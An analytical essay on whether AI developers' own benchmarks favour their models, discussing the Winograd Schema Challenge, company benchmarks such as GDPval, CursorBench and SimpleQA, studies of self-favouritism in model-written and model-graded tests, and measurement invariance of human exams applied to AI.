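Davis's positive argument is that researchers writing a test for AI can ignore the constraints on standardized exams. Millions of students take those exams each year, and the results affect their futures, so the questions have to follow the curriculum, stay equally difficult from year to year, and be simple enough for a machine or a fairly inexpert grader to mark.

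Researchers can ask about things that "any fool knows". No examiner would ask pupils whether they can fold a watermelon, because they would all get it right. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) proposes a test made up of such questions and explains how to write them. One technique is to ask about something so obviously impossible that nobody has bothered to say so on the web, such as getting a tomato inside a whole watermelon without cutting the watermelon. Developers would soon notice if the answer to every strange question was "impossible", so Davis would also include things that are possible but pointless, like putting a tomato on top of a watermelon. Another technique is to require facts that usually appear in separate places, for example by asking whether George, who has accidentally poured a little bleach into his milk, can drink it if he's careful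 not to swallow any of the bleach.

Besides exam-style questions, Davis suggested having programs make sense of textbooks and equipment manuals, or guide robots. Such tasks are harder to score, but he thought it better to work on "the right problem with an imperfect metric" than on the wrong problem with a perfect one. In the 2015 paper he also gave a reason to keep some multiple-choice tests. Researchers working on a task like controlling a robot would neglect common sense, because it is only a small part of the task and probably the part with the least short-term payoff.

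### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Researchers don't always write tests that suit the methods of their day. Davis had already helped to write one that was meant to defeat them. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed testing machines with sentences like this one:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

The program has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Every item in the challenge belongs to a pair like this, and the program sees only one of the two sentences, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, is right for one sentence in each pair and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing, while people score around 95%.

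The item also has to be what Levesque and colleagues call Google-proof, meaning that a large collection of text would not help much in answering it. They rejected a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since a program could learn from word counts that pills are never pregnant. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Racecars and speed often appear together in text, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

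Items that meet these conditions are hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the published collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month at about three pairs an hour.

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best, which used a neural network, correctly answered 58% of a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on encoded knowledge, an approach close to Davis's own (he had published a logical analysis of the trophy sentence), and they did no better than chance. If the authors' ideas about how to solve the problem had slanted the test, these systems should have benefited. A single small contest is only weak evidence that author bias is small.

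Language models trained on large amounts of text then beat the test within a few months. In May 2019 a system by Kocijan and others scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had scored 90.1%.

Some of the items were easier than intended. Other researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 (13.6%), including one about a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the owner has to get "it" repaired. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these items can't explain a score of 90%. According to a later analysis cited by Kocijan and colleagues, lax scoring and knowledge picked up from the training text also raised scores. Correcting for these problems lowered the models' scores significantly. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites another study in which changing the tense of a sentence or swapping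 in a synonym could cause the models to make mistakes.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concedes that the 2012 paper did not anticipate the power of neural networks or how subtle the patterns they find in words could be. But in February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had emailed Davis to predict that the challenge would attract "very smart engineering types" looking for clever tricks to solve one narrow kind of problem. Ed Hovy, a computational linguist, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. In the 2022 paper, Davis and his co-authors say that these critics were right and that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense.

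The challenge supports Davis's view in that it shows researchers can write a test that current methods fail, including methods they favour themselves. But it also shows they can be badly wrong about what a test measures. That mistake wasn't due to author bias, and an outsider could just as easily have made it. Still, it weakens Davis's case, which depends partly on researchers knowing how machines go wrong, because what they knew in 2012 was out of date by 2019.

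### Why companies write benchmarks now

Today's developers mostly give practical reasons for writing their own tests. One is that old tests become too easy. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of science questions from OpenAI, notes that GPT-4 scored 39% on the earlier benchmark GPQA in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

A developer also knows where its models fail, including models that nobody outside the company can use. While writing the FrontierScience questions, contributors tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or rewrote those the models answered correctly. Wang and colleagues expect this to have biased the test against those models, which is the opposite of the bias feared in the fox-and-chicken argument. OpenAI also used its own GPT-5 to grade answers to the more open-ended research questions. Wang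 and colleagues report no meaningful difference between grading by models and grading by people, but a rival might reasonably want to repeat that check.

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, writes its own benchmark because it thinks the public ones have drifted away from what programmers do. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives four complaints:

- Public tests cover the wrong tasks, such as isolated bug fixes or abstract puzzles like computing chess moves.
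- They spell out each task in unnatural detail, or mark down valid solutions that their authors didn't think of.
- Models have often seen the answers in training.
- The tests mostly check whether code works, and ignore its readability, cost and speed.

Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' sessions with AI coding agents. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. The instructions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in the public tests.

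The last reason is that developers can afford to hire experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, such as lawyers and engineers. These experts had 14 years' experience on average and wrote 1,320 tasks, each of which would typically take a professional seven hours. For the 220 public tasks, other experts compared each model's work with a human's without being told which was which. Each model produced three answers per task, and three people graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year.

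These are good reasons to write new tests, but some are stronger reasons than others for developers to write them. A university or a government could have paid the same professionals to write GDPval's tasks. But outsiders could not have tried draft questions on OpenAI's unreleased models unless OpenAI gave them access.

OpenAI paid experts to write the tasks in GDPval but decided itself what the benchmark would cover, so the experts were only partly its authors. OpenAI chose occupations that it classed as predominantly digital, left out work that depends on proprietary software or on talking to other people, and put the full context of each task in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues list most of these choices as limitations. These choices probably make the tasks easier for language models in general, so they affect how close AI seems to be to replacing an accountant more than which company's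 model comes first.

Cursor trained its own model, Composer 2, on tasks in an environment that imitates real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. Its benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from real Cursor sessions and runs on the same infrastructure as the training. Cursor also tracked the model's performance on CursorBench tasks during training. The similarity between training and test makes the score useful to programmers who use Cursor, but it may give Composer 2 an unearned advantage when someone is choosing a model for another company's tool, even if Cursor selected every task fairly.

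Cursor has a reason to want accurate scores. It offers its customers other companies' models as well as its own, and according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, it runs all models through CursorBench. A slanted test would mislead its own engineers about which models work. This is a strong argument for letting a developer write the tests it uses internally. The argument is weaker when the developer also puts the score at the top of an announcement, as Cursor did with Composer 2, because a flattering score then benefits the developer even if it's inaccurate.

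### Secret questions

Davis objected to exams covered by non-disclosure agreements, arguing that the loss of open discussion far outweighed the benefit of using an officially backed test. Companies now have a strong reason to keep questions secret anyway.

OpenAI found flaws in a benchmark it had helped to make. In 2024 it hired engineers to check the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real bug fixes in public code, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That's about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole test, even though three engineers had checked each one before release. OpenAI also tested its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and found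 that all of them could recall the original fix or specific details for at least some problems.

OpenAI concluded that the field needs "original, privately authored benchmarks", although they take a lot of resources. Davis wrote before developers trained models on much of the public web, but the 2012 Winograd paper had already noted that the test would stay Google-proof only if nobody posted the answers online. Davis also seems not to have objected to secrecy as such. In 2015 he wrote 60 more Winograd schemas for a planned contest, and as of 2022 he and his colleagues had not published them.

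Releasing part of a test partly addresses both concerns. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and 160 of more than 700 FrontierScience questions. Outsiders can discuss the public questions, and OpenAI can use the hidden FrontierScience questions to check whether models have memorised the public ones. Cursor has released only a few examples from CursorBench, at least one of them shortened and obscured, so Davis's objection applies to it almost in full. Cursor has revised the tasks several times, most recently adding long jobs such as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). This keeps the test current, but outsiders can't judge whether the new tasks suit Composer better than the old ones.

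A held-out test set protects a comparison if every developer is kept away from it. If OpenAI writes a private test, its rivals can't train on the questions, but OpenAI's staff know what is in them. Even without training on those questions, OpenAI could benefit by working on the skills the test rewards.

### From a research community to one company

Davis was defending a community of researchers, and his argument is weaker when a single company writes the test. Suppose ten groups each write a tenth of a benchmark, and each group's own system gains four points on the items that group wrote. Every system then gains 0.4 points overall, and the ranking doesn't change. If one of the groups writes the whole test, its system gains four points and the others gain nothing. A community gives less protection against this bias when its members all favour the same method, because a system built another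 way would be at a disadvantage on every item.

His purpose was different too. Davis wanted to know whether AI was making progress in understanding basic science, and a test that misses most of what a machine doesn't know is a poor guide to that, whoever comes first on it. Buyers comparing two similar language models need a ranking, where mismatch largely cancels out but author bias doesn't. Davis could be right that exams distort more and the buyers could still be better off with an exam. (Rivals' models have come top on both GDPval and CursorBench, so a developer's bias, if there is one, doesn't always decide the result.)

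The larger gap in the argument is that Davis compares researchers' tests only with exams written for people. Most of his points in favour of researchers support tests designed for machines, whoever writes them. An independent scientist who knows how AI systems fail could ask about folding watermelons, set tasks for robots, and ignore the school curriculum without having a system in the contest. To show that developers should write the tests, Davis needed to argue that such scientists are too rare, too poorly funded or too far from the technology to do it well. That might have been easy to argue in 2014, since few people outside AI research would have known where the programs went wrong. It's harder now that anyone can pay to use most of the leading models and see their mistakes. Outsiders still lack access to unreleased models and to records of how customers use the released ones, but a developer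 could share some of both without writing the test.

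## Whether test items favour the systems of the people who write them

Davis predicted that developers who write their own tests will distort the results only a little. To check that, we need to know how much an author's choice of items can change a score.

Suppose a field contains equal numbers of two types of problem, X and Y. System A solves 90% of the X problems and 30% of the Y problems. System B does the reverse, so each solves 60% of the field. If A's developer writes a test in which 70% of the items are of type X, A scores 72% and B scores 48%. Even if every question is fair and the answer key is correct, A's 24-point lead comes entirely from the mix of items.

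The false lead is (2x − 1) × d, where x is the share of X items and d is the difference between a system's success rates on its better and worse types (60 points here). It shrinks when the author tilts the test less, and would be 6 points with 55% X items. It also shrinks when the systems have similar strengths. If A solved 65% of X items and 55% of Y items, and B the reverse, the test with 70% X items would put A ahead by only 4 points.

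Today's leading language models have broadly similar strengths, but they can differ widely on narrow types of question. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six models on whether a given version of a software package meets a stated requirement. All six answered correctly every time on 34 questions about the ordinary form of one Python rule. On 33 questions about unusual cases of the same rule, such as whether version 2 counts as a release of 2.0 (it does), Claude Opus scored 100% and GPT-5.1 scored 21%. A test containing only ordinary cases would therefore show a tie between these two models, while one containing only unusual cases would show a 79-point gap. An author who didn't know about the unusual cases would leave them out and unintentionally favour GPT-5.1.

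Davis's sample problems show how a tilt like this can arise innocently. He favoured containers and left out circuits, which he said don't lend themselves to common sense. He also included a comparatively large number of astronomy problems, partly because he likes the subject. A practice test for the physics SAT that he analysed had six circuit problems out of 75 and one on celestial mechanics. A program that was good at circuits could earn 8% of the marks from them on that exam, but nothing on Davis's problems. A program built on his research into containers would gain marks on his problems but not on the exam. Neither selection is obviously right, so a tilt is hard to prove even when the author admits to it.

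### Tests written by language models

A direct experiment would have many developers each write a test of the same ability, then run every system on every test. This would be slow and expensive with people, but it is cheap with language models, because a model can write a test in minutes and then take it alongside the other models.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for each translation task, then had all three models translate them. Most of the tasks were translations into English from languages in which the models are weak, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

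That result combines the effects of writing the test and marking it. To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues had a separate scoring program rate the translations. They then compared each model's average place (first, second or third) on its own texts with its place on the other two models' texts. Averaged over four languages, writing the texts improved Gemini's place by 0.12, GPT-4.1's by 0.24 and Claude's by 0.09. When the models also did the grading, the improvements were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55. Writing the test set could flip a ranking by itself, as Xu and colleagues say, but a quarter of a place will only reorder systems that are already close. When the models wrote their texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the effect of writing the test was less than a tenth of a place in either direction.

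The bias seems to come from what models do in a language they handle poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained repetitive loops, and one Aymara text repeated a single word more than 50 times. When the three models translated Gemini's garbled Aymara, 90.4% of Gemini's own translations kept the repetition, compared with 94.2% for each of the other two. Gemini therefore handled these texts slightly better than its rivals did, even though nobody would think of using them to help it.

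Xu and colleagues also found that when a model had to supply a translation along with each text, it wrote texts that were easier to translate well. They infer that the models avoided texts they could not translate well. Human authors may share this bias, since a person who has to provide an answer key will also tend to stay with questions she can answer.

SemVerBench suggests the opposite. Its 240 yes-or-no questions came in equal parts from official software test suites and from three models, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. All three models got the same instruction to write difficult questions. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers, used two independently written programs to answer each question, and kept only the questions on which the programs agreed. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions from its own family and from the other two.

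| Model | Own family's questions | Other two families' questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

Five of the six models did better on their own family's questions, but none of those differences is statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini, did significantly worse on its own family's questions. Chen and Liu conclude that there is no significant self-favouritism. But with only 60 questions from each family, a difference would have to reach about 12 points to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a five-point bias.

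The raw differences also mix author bias with difficulty, since Gemini may have written the hardest questions for everyone. Averaging the differences across the three families roughly corrects for this, if a hard question lowers every model's score by about the same number of points. The averages are +2.9 for Claude, +7.7 for GPT and −13.9 for Gemini, and their mean is −1.1. By this estimate, models gained nothing from questions written by their own family, although with so few questions the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

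The answer key is probably a large part of the reason one experiment found a bias and the other did not. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with its ratio on an existing test written by people. The ratio was higher on the models' own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average accuracy is 60%, these differences are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

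They then changed one ingredient at a time. The middle columns convert the results to points, again for a group that averages 60%.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding | Share of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer key only | 5.5 points | 3.3 points | 67–80% |
| The choice of questions only | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 11–18% |
| The wording only | 1.2 points | 0.4 points | 9–15% |

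The parts add up to more than the whole, so they evidently overlap. A model that gets a problem wrong while writing the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and so gets credit for a wrong answer. Another model, o3-mini, judged about 12% of the answers in the original keys to be wrong. Chen and Liu removed this source of bias by having programs determine the answers. Translation has no single correct answer, which leaves more room for the author's style to matter and for a grader to prefer its own style.

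The row for the choice of questions is closest to what Davis and his critics disagree about, and the effect it shows, half a point to one and a half points, is small. But models are imperfect stand-ins for developers. Wrong answer keys should matter less when people write the test, because a person's mistakes usually won't match her system's unless she lets the system draft or check the key. The choice of questions could matter more, because a developer has a record of her system's past failures and something to gain, and the models in these experiments had neither.

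The results apply more directly when people and models write a test together, as they often do now. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. People wrote the questions, and ChatGPT flagged ones that broke the rules and lightly rewrote the rest.

Two further results support Davis's case for letting a whole community write the tests. After Yuan and colleagues corrected the questions individually, the average bias was 0.031 when they pooled tests from three models and 0.008 when they pooled tests from seven. Xu and colleagues also had their three models write and grade a Bemba test for three weaker systems, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. All three models ranked the systems in that order, and Gemini did not rate Gemma, which also comes from Google, noticeably higher than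 GPT-4.1 and Claude did. A developer's test may therefore be a reasonable guide to systems other than its own, at least when they differ clearly in quality.

### Whose model comes first

Leading developers publish benchmarks and run their rivals' models on them, so it's easy to check whose model came first. The table covers five such benchmarks from OpenAI and Google. Besides SimpleQA and GDPval, it includes three from Google:

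- FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's long answers stick to a document it has been given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced it, and the first results come from a survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).
- SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, described by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*.
- The FACTS Leaderboard averages four tests of factual accuracy, including a new version of FACTS Grounding. Its source is Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

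| Benchmark | Written by | Top model in the first results | Top model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| FACTS Grounding (2025) | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| GDPval (2025) | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| FACTS Leaderboard (2025) | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |

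The developer's own model led on four of the five benchmarks. Five are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the three from Google have some authors in common. SimpleQA's first results covered only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so o1-preview faced models from just one other company. More importantly, a developer's model may come first because it is the best. To tell whether the test favoured it, we need the same models' scores on someone else's test of the same ability.

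SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified come close to providing this. OpenAI wrote the original questions, and Google then decided which to keep and corrected some of the answers. Haas and colleagues ran the same models on both versions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grading both. On OpenAI's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 and GPT-5 scored 50.5. On Google's version, they scored 55.6 and 52.3. Gemini's lead was smaller on the version its own developer had edited (3.3 points against 4.6).

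The change of 1.3 points could easily be chance with 1,000 questions, so it doesn't show that Google put itself at a disadvantage. But if Google's choices had strongly favoured Gemini, its lead should have grown. Google made many choices that could have tilted the result. It removed near-duplicates (OpenAI's version had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded), rebalanced the topics, and dropped 809 questions because the websites behind them restrict AI companies' use of their content. However, Google could only select from questions that OpenAI had already collected, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a developer writes its own questions.

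The FACTS Leaderboard started from Google's own idea of what factual accuracy involves. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8 overall and GPT-5, the best model from another company, scored 61.8. Most of that lead comes from one of the four tests, which asks factual questions without letting the model search the web. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 20.6 points on it. Without that test, Gemini 3 Pro would still lead by 66.3 to 63.8, so it would stay ahead of GPT-5 even if Google had included the test because Gemini is good at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in second place, beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points overall and would fall behind it without that test.

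The scoring rule mattered more in the test with images. An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first under that rule with 46.9%, against 44.1% for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. The Gemini models tended to include more of the essential facts, while the GPT models contradicted fewer known facts. If Google had scored only contradictions, GPT models would have taken the top three places. There are good reasons to require both, but the example shows that an author can change which model wins by changing only the scoring rule.

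On GDPval, OpenAI's choice of tasks may even have helped a rival. Expert graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as a professional's or better, the highest share of any model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude did better on files such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. In the terms of the invented example, those are types X and Y, and a developer who wanted to win would have set more plain-text tasks. (The grading was blind, but graders may sometimes have guessed which model they were reading. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

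### Leads that don't come from the questions

The pattern looks much stronger among companies that sell software for reading scanned documents and PDFs. Omer (2026), in *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, found ten benchmarks in this field that included a system connected to the benchmark's creator or sponsor. All ten systems ranked in the top three, and seven ranked first. Omer writes for Artifex, which makes a competing product and benefits if buyers distrust its rivals' benchmarks. The count is easy to check, though, and Omer admits that Artifex would expect to score near the top of any benchmark it published. The result resembles what Howe and Dahlman found among planning programs.

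Ten out of ten could occur even if none of the questions were slanted. Suppose many companies with equally good products each write a fair test of ten products, and publish it only if their own comes in the top three. They would publish about 30% of the tests, and every published test would show its author's product in the top three. Omer lists selective publication as one of four explanations. The others are that companies write questions about problems they have already worked on, that they know how to set up their own product better than a rival's, and that they keep tuning it against the benchmark after publication. Only the choice of problems is author bias in the sense used here.

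Tuning probably explains some of the ten results, because Omer took the scores on 1 September 2026 and not at each benchmark's launch. A developer that checks every new version against its own benchmark will gradually improve on it, even if the questions were neutral at first. Scores on other benchmarks can reveal the combined effect of tuning and slanted questions, but can't easily separate the two. Tencent's HunyuanOCR came first with 92.42 on a benchmark created by Tencent researchers and 18th with 89.95 on one from another group. The questions on the Tencent benchmark may have been easier for it, Tencent may have tuned it more to that benchmark, or the two benchmarks may have tested different skills.

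The effect of set-up is easier to measure. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that OpenAI had not written. Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while OpenAI listed scores for the other models without that technique. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the difference in set-up accounted for 1.5 points of GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead.

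In GDPval, OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files. In a separate experiment, OpenAI wrote instructions telling GPT-5 to check its work, which raised GPT-5's win rate by five points, but it didn't try to write equally helpful instructions for Claude. OpenAI kept the experiment out of the main comparison, but the result shows how much a developer could gain by preparing only its own model.

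Companies also choose which results to publish. Chan noticed that the same announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four. Similarly, the unfair comparisons that McGreivy counted in fluid mechanics came from the choice of competitors rather than the choice of test problems.

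Many benchmarks now use a language model to mark the answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate their own and one another's answers to 596 prompts, and used human ratings to allow for real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than equally good answers by other models, and tended to favour models from the same company. Some models showed almost no such bias, and the smallest Llama model marked its own answers down. A developer that uses its own model as the grader could therefore gain points even when the questions favour no system. Google used graders from three companies for the original FACTS Grounding (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The risk is smaller for SimpleQA, where the grader mostly decides whether a short answer matches the key.

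### When authors make a test hard for their own model

A developer that filters questions against its own model, as OpenAI did for FrontierScience, can bias a benchmark against itself.

In the invented example, suppose A's developer collects equal numbers of X and Y problems and keeps only those that A gets wrong. A misses 10% of the X problems and 70% of the Y problems, so seven-eighths of the remaining questions are of type Y. A scores zero on this test. If A's failures within each type are unrelated to B's, B scores 82.5%, although both systems solve 60% of the field. Suppose the developer then releases a successor that solves everything A could, plus half of what A missed. The successor solves 80% of the field but scores 50% on the filtered test, 32.5 points below B. Real models share many of their failures, so this filtering normally penalises the developer's own systems much less than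 in the example, but it still penalises them.

OpenAI used a mild version of this filter for SimpleQA. Question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question if at least one answer was wrong, so a question that GPT-4 usually got right could still be included. Wei and colleagues recognised that the questions might be hard only for OpenAI's models, and used Claude as a check. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, so the questions were not easy for Claude. But Claude declined to answer far more often, and among the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The comparison can't show how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score, because there are no scores for the discarded questions.

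OpenAI was stricter with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research tool could not solve the questions. A rival's search tool with different weaknesses would start with an advantage.

When Google made SimpleQA Verified, it used a filter that worked against its own model as well as its competitors'. At several stages it preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were not used in the filter but belong to the same family as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. GPT-5 gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek R1 gained 1.4, though neither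 gain was statistically significant. Google also corrected wrong answers and changed the mix of topics, so the filter may not explain all of these changes. Still, they suggest that such a filter can lower a model's score by a few points and may also lower the scores of other models in the same family.

For the FACTS Leaderboard questions that models had to answer from memory, Google instead filtered against a group of open-source models. The main results cover only models that companies offer as paid services, so none of the ranked models had served as a filter. This spared Gemini the handicap that OpenAI accepted for its own models with SimpleQA. Two developers can both describe their questions as adversarially selected even if only one has made the test harder for its own model. To tell which way the selection leans, a reader has to know which models the developer used as the filter.

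## How far tests written for people mismeasure machines

Exam boards also filter their questions, but they do so by trying out drafts on hundreds or thousands of students before a high-stakes exam. They look for questions that do little to separate strong students from weak ones, as Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank describe in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025). A question that everybody gets right adds the same mark to every score, so it doesn't help tell students apart. If a share p of students answer correctly, the variance of the marks is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when they all do.

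Boards also check how closely success on each question correlates with the score on the rest of the test. A correlation below 0.2 usually counts as too low. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues calculated these correlations for a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. Three questions that 92% to 94% of the students answered correctly had correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04.

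Examiners can safely leave out what everyone knows when the test-takers are people. Suppose a subject consists of 100 facts, 60 too obvious to test and 40 hard enough to include. A student who scores 80% on the exam probably knows 32 of the harder facts and all 60 obvious ones, for a total of 92. A program with the same score also knows about 32 of the harder facts, but it may know anywhere from none to all of the obvious ones, so its total could be anything from 32 to 92.

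Davis imagines a program that can manipulate the equations of general relativity but has no knowledge of how things work in the ordinary world. He thinks advanced science requires this everyday knowledge too. Anyone following a chemistry experiment has to know that liquid will spill from a test tube held upside down, which no textbook mentions.

### What Davis found in two exams

Real SAT physics papers were secret, so Davis analysed a practice test from Kaplan, a test-preparation company. He liked much of it, including the variety of its 75 questions and the fact that 28 of them needed no calculation. But only eight drew on knowledge of the real world, and most of those did so only slightly. He judged this strictly and didn't count a car that could just as well be an abstract mass, or pulleys and batteries in their usual roles. One of the eight mentions gas escaping from a soft drink bottle,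 but a program could ignore the bottle and find the answer from the phrase "degree of disorder".

The best of the eight questions describes a passenger on a plane with the window shades down, who holds up a necklace chain with a ring on the end. The chain points straight at the floor. The student has to work out whether the plane could be standing still, flying steadily, speeding up or slowing down. That requires knowing how a plane's floor lies relative to its wings and how a ring hangs from a chain. Davis found nothing close to this in the other 74 questions. He suggests such questions are rare because they may be unfair to students who have never flown. Fairness to people is therefore a second reason for examiners to leave out everyday knowledge.

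Practically every question on the fourth-grade Regents test, by contrast, involves the real world. Davis thought its biology questions had some value for testing machines and praised one about an experiment with two plants, one by a sunny window and one in a dark room. He called the physics questions "entirely inadequate" because they were few, covered unimportant facts and contained mistakes.

One question, from 2011, is why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Davis objects that a bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so once there is enough friction to prevent slipping, more should hardly matter. With very little friction, as on ice, nobody can ride at all. He attributes the difference to bumps in the rough road. The examiners presumably meant "friction" loosely, as anything that slows a bicycle down,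 but a program that took the word strictly would lose the mark.

The question about noon temperatures in March has a different fault, which is that a program can give the expected answer just by continuing a number sequence. Writing a program that notices that weather doesn't behave like this would be much harder. Davis feared that many such questions would tempt researchers to build good test-takers instead of good reasoners about physics. He also noticed that the Regents test used very similar questions from year to year, so a program trained on some years would do unrealistically well on others. This is a reason for some caution about Aristo's scores, even on exams that appeared after the project began.

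Davis's own questions are very different. In one, a few peanuts are in a jar with a tight lid. Joe shakes the jar and puts it back on the table. Where are the peanuts? The next question is the same, except that the peanuts start out on the table beside the jar. Like the question about folding a watermelon to fit it into a sandwich bag, these would be pointless in a physics exam, because any student who can work out the charge on an electroscope could answer them.

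People tend to assume the same of a machine, as the headlines about ConceptNet's verbal IQ test showed. The paper's title originally mentioned a four-year-old, but the researchers later changed it to one about measuring performance on the test. Davis thinks no AI program has a mental age, because its mix of abilities and disabilities doesn't match any human's.

His analysis shows what knowledge two exams left out, but it is one expert's reading of one practice paper and a few years of another test. It can't show whether any particular program lacks that knowledge.

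### Calibrated on people

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection to human tests that would apply even if an exam left nothing out. They compare giving a language model a human test with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that it was dead.

Psychologists assume that a person's answer to a test question depends on an underlying trait that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability. In the simplest version:

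answer to question i = aᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise

Here aᵢ is a constant, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects answers to that question. The test's designers estimate both from the answers of a sample of people. They can then use the test on other people from the same population, but they have no grounds to assume the same values hold for a language model.

Among medical students, success on a question about drug interactions might correlate strongly with skill at reasoning about patients, because students who remember the answer have usually learned both. A model that has memorised much of the medical literature could answer correctly without being able to reason about patients, so a correct answer from the model would be weaker evidence of that skill.

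The formal requirement, measurement invariance, is that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check this by estimating the loadings separately for people and models and comparing them. If the loadings differ significantly, equal scores do not mean the same thing in both groups. Sühr and colleagues argue that anyone who reads a model's exam score as evidence of a human trait should do this check first.

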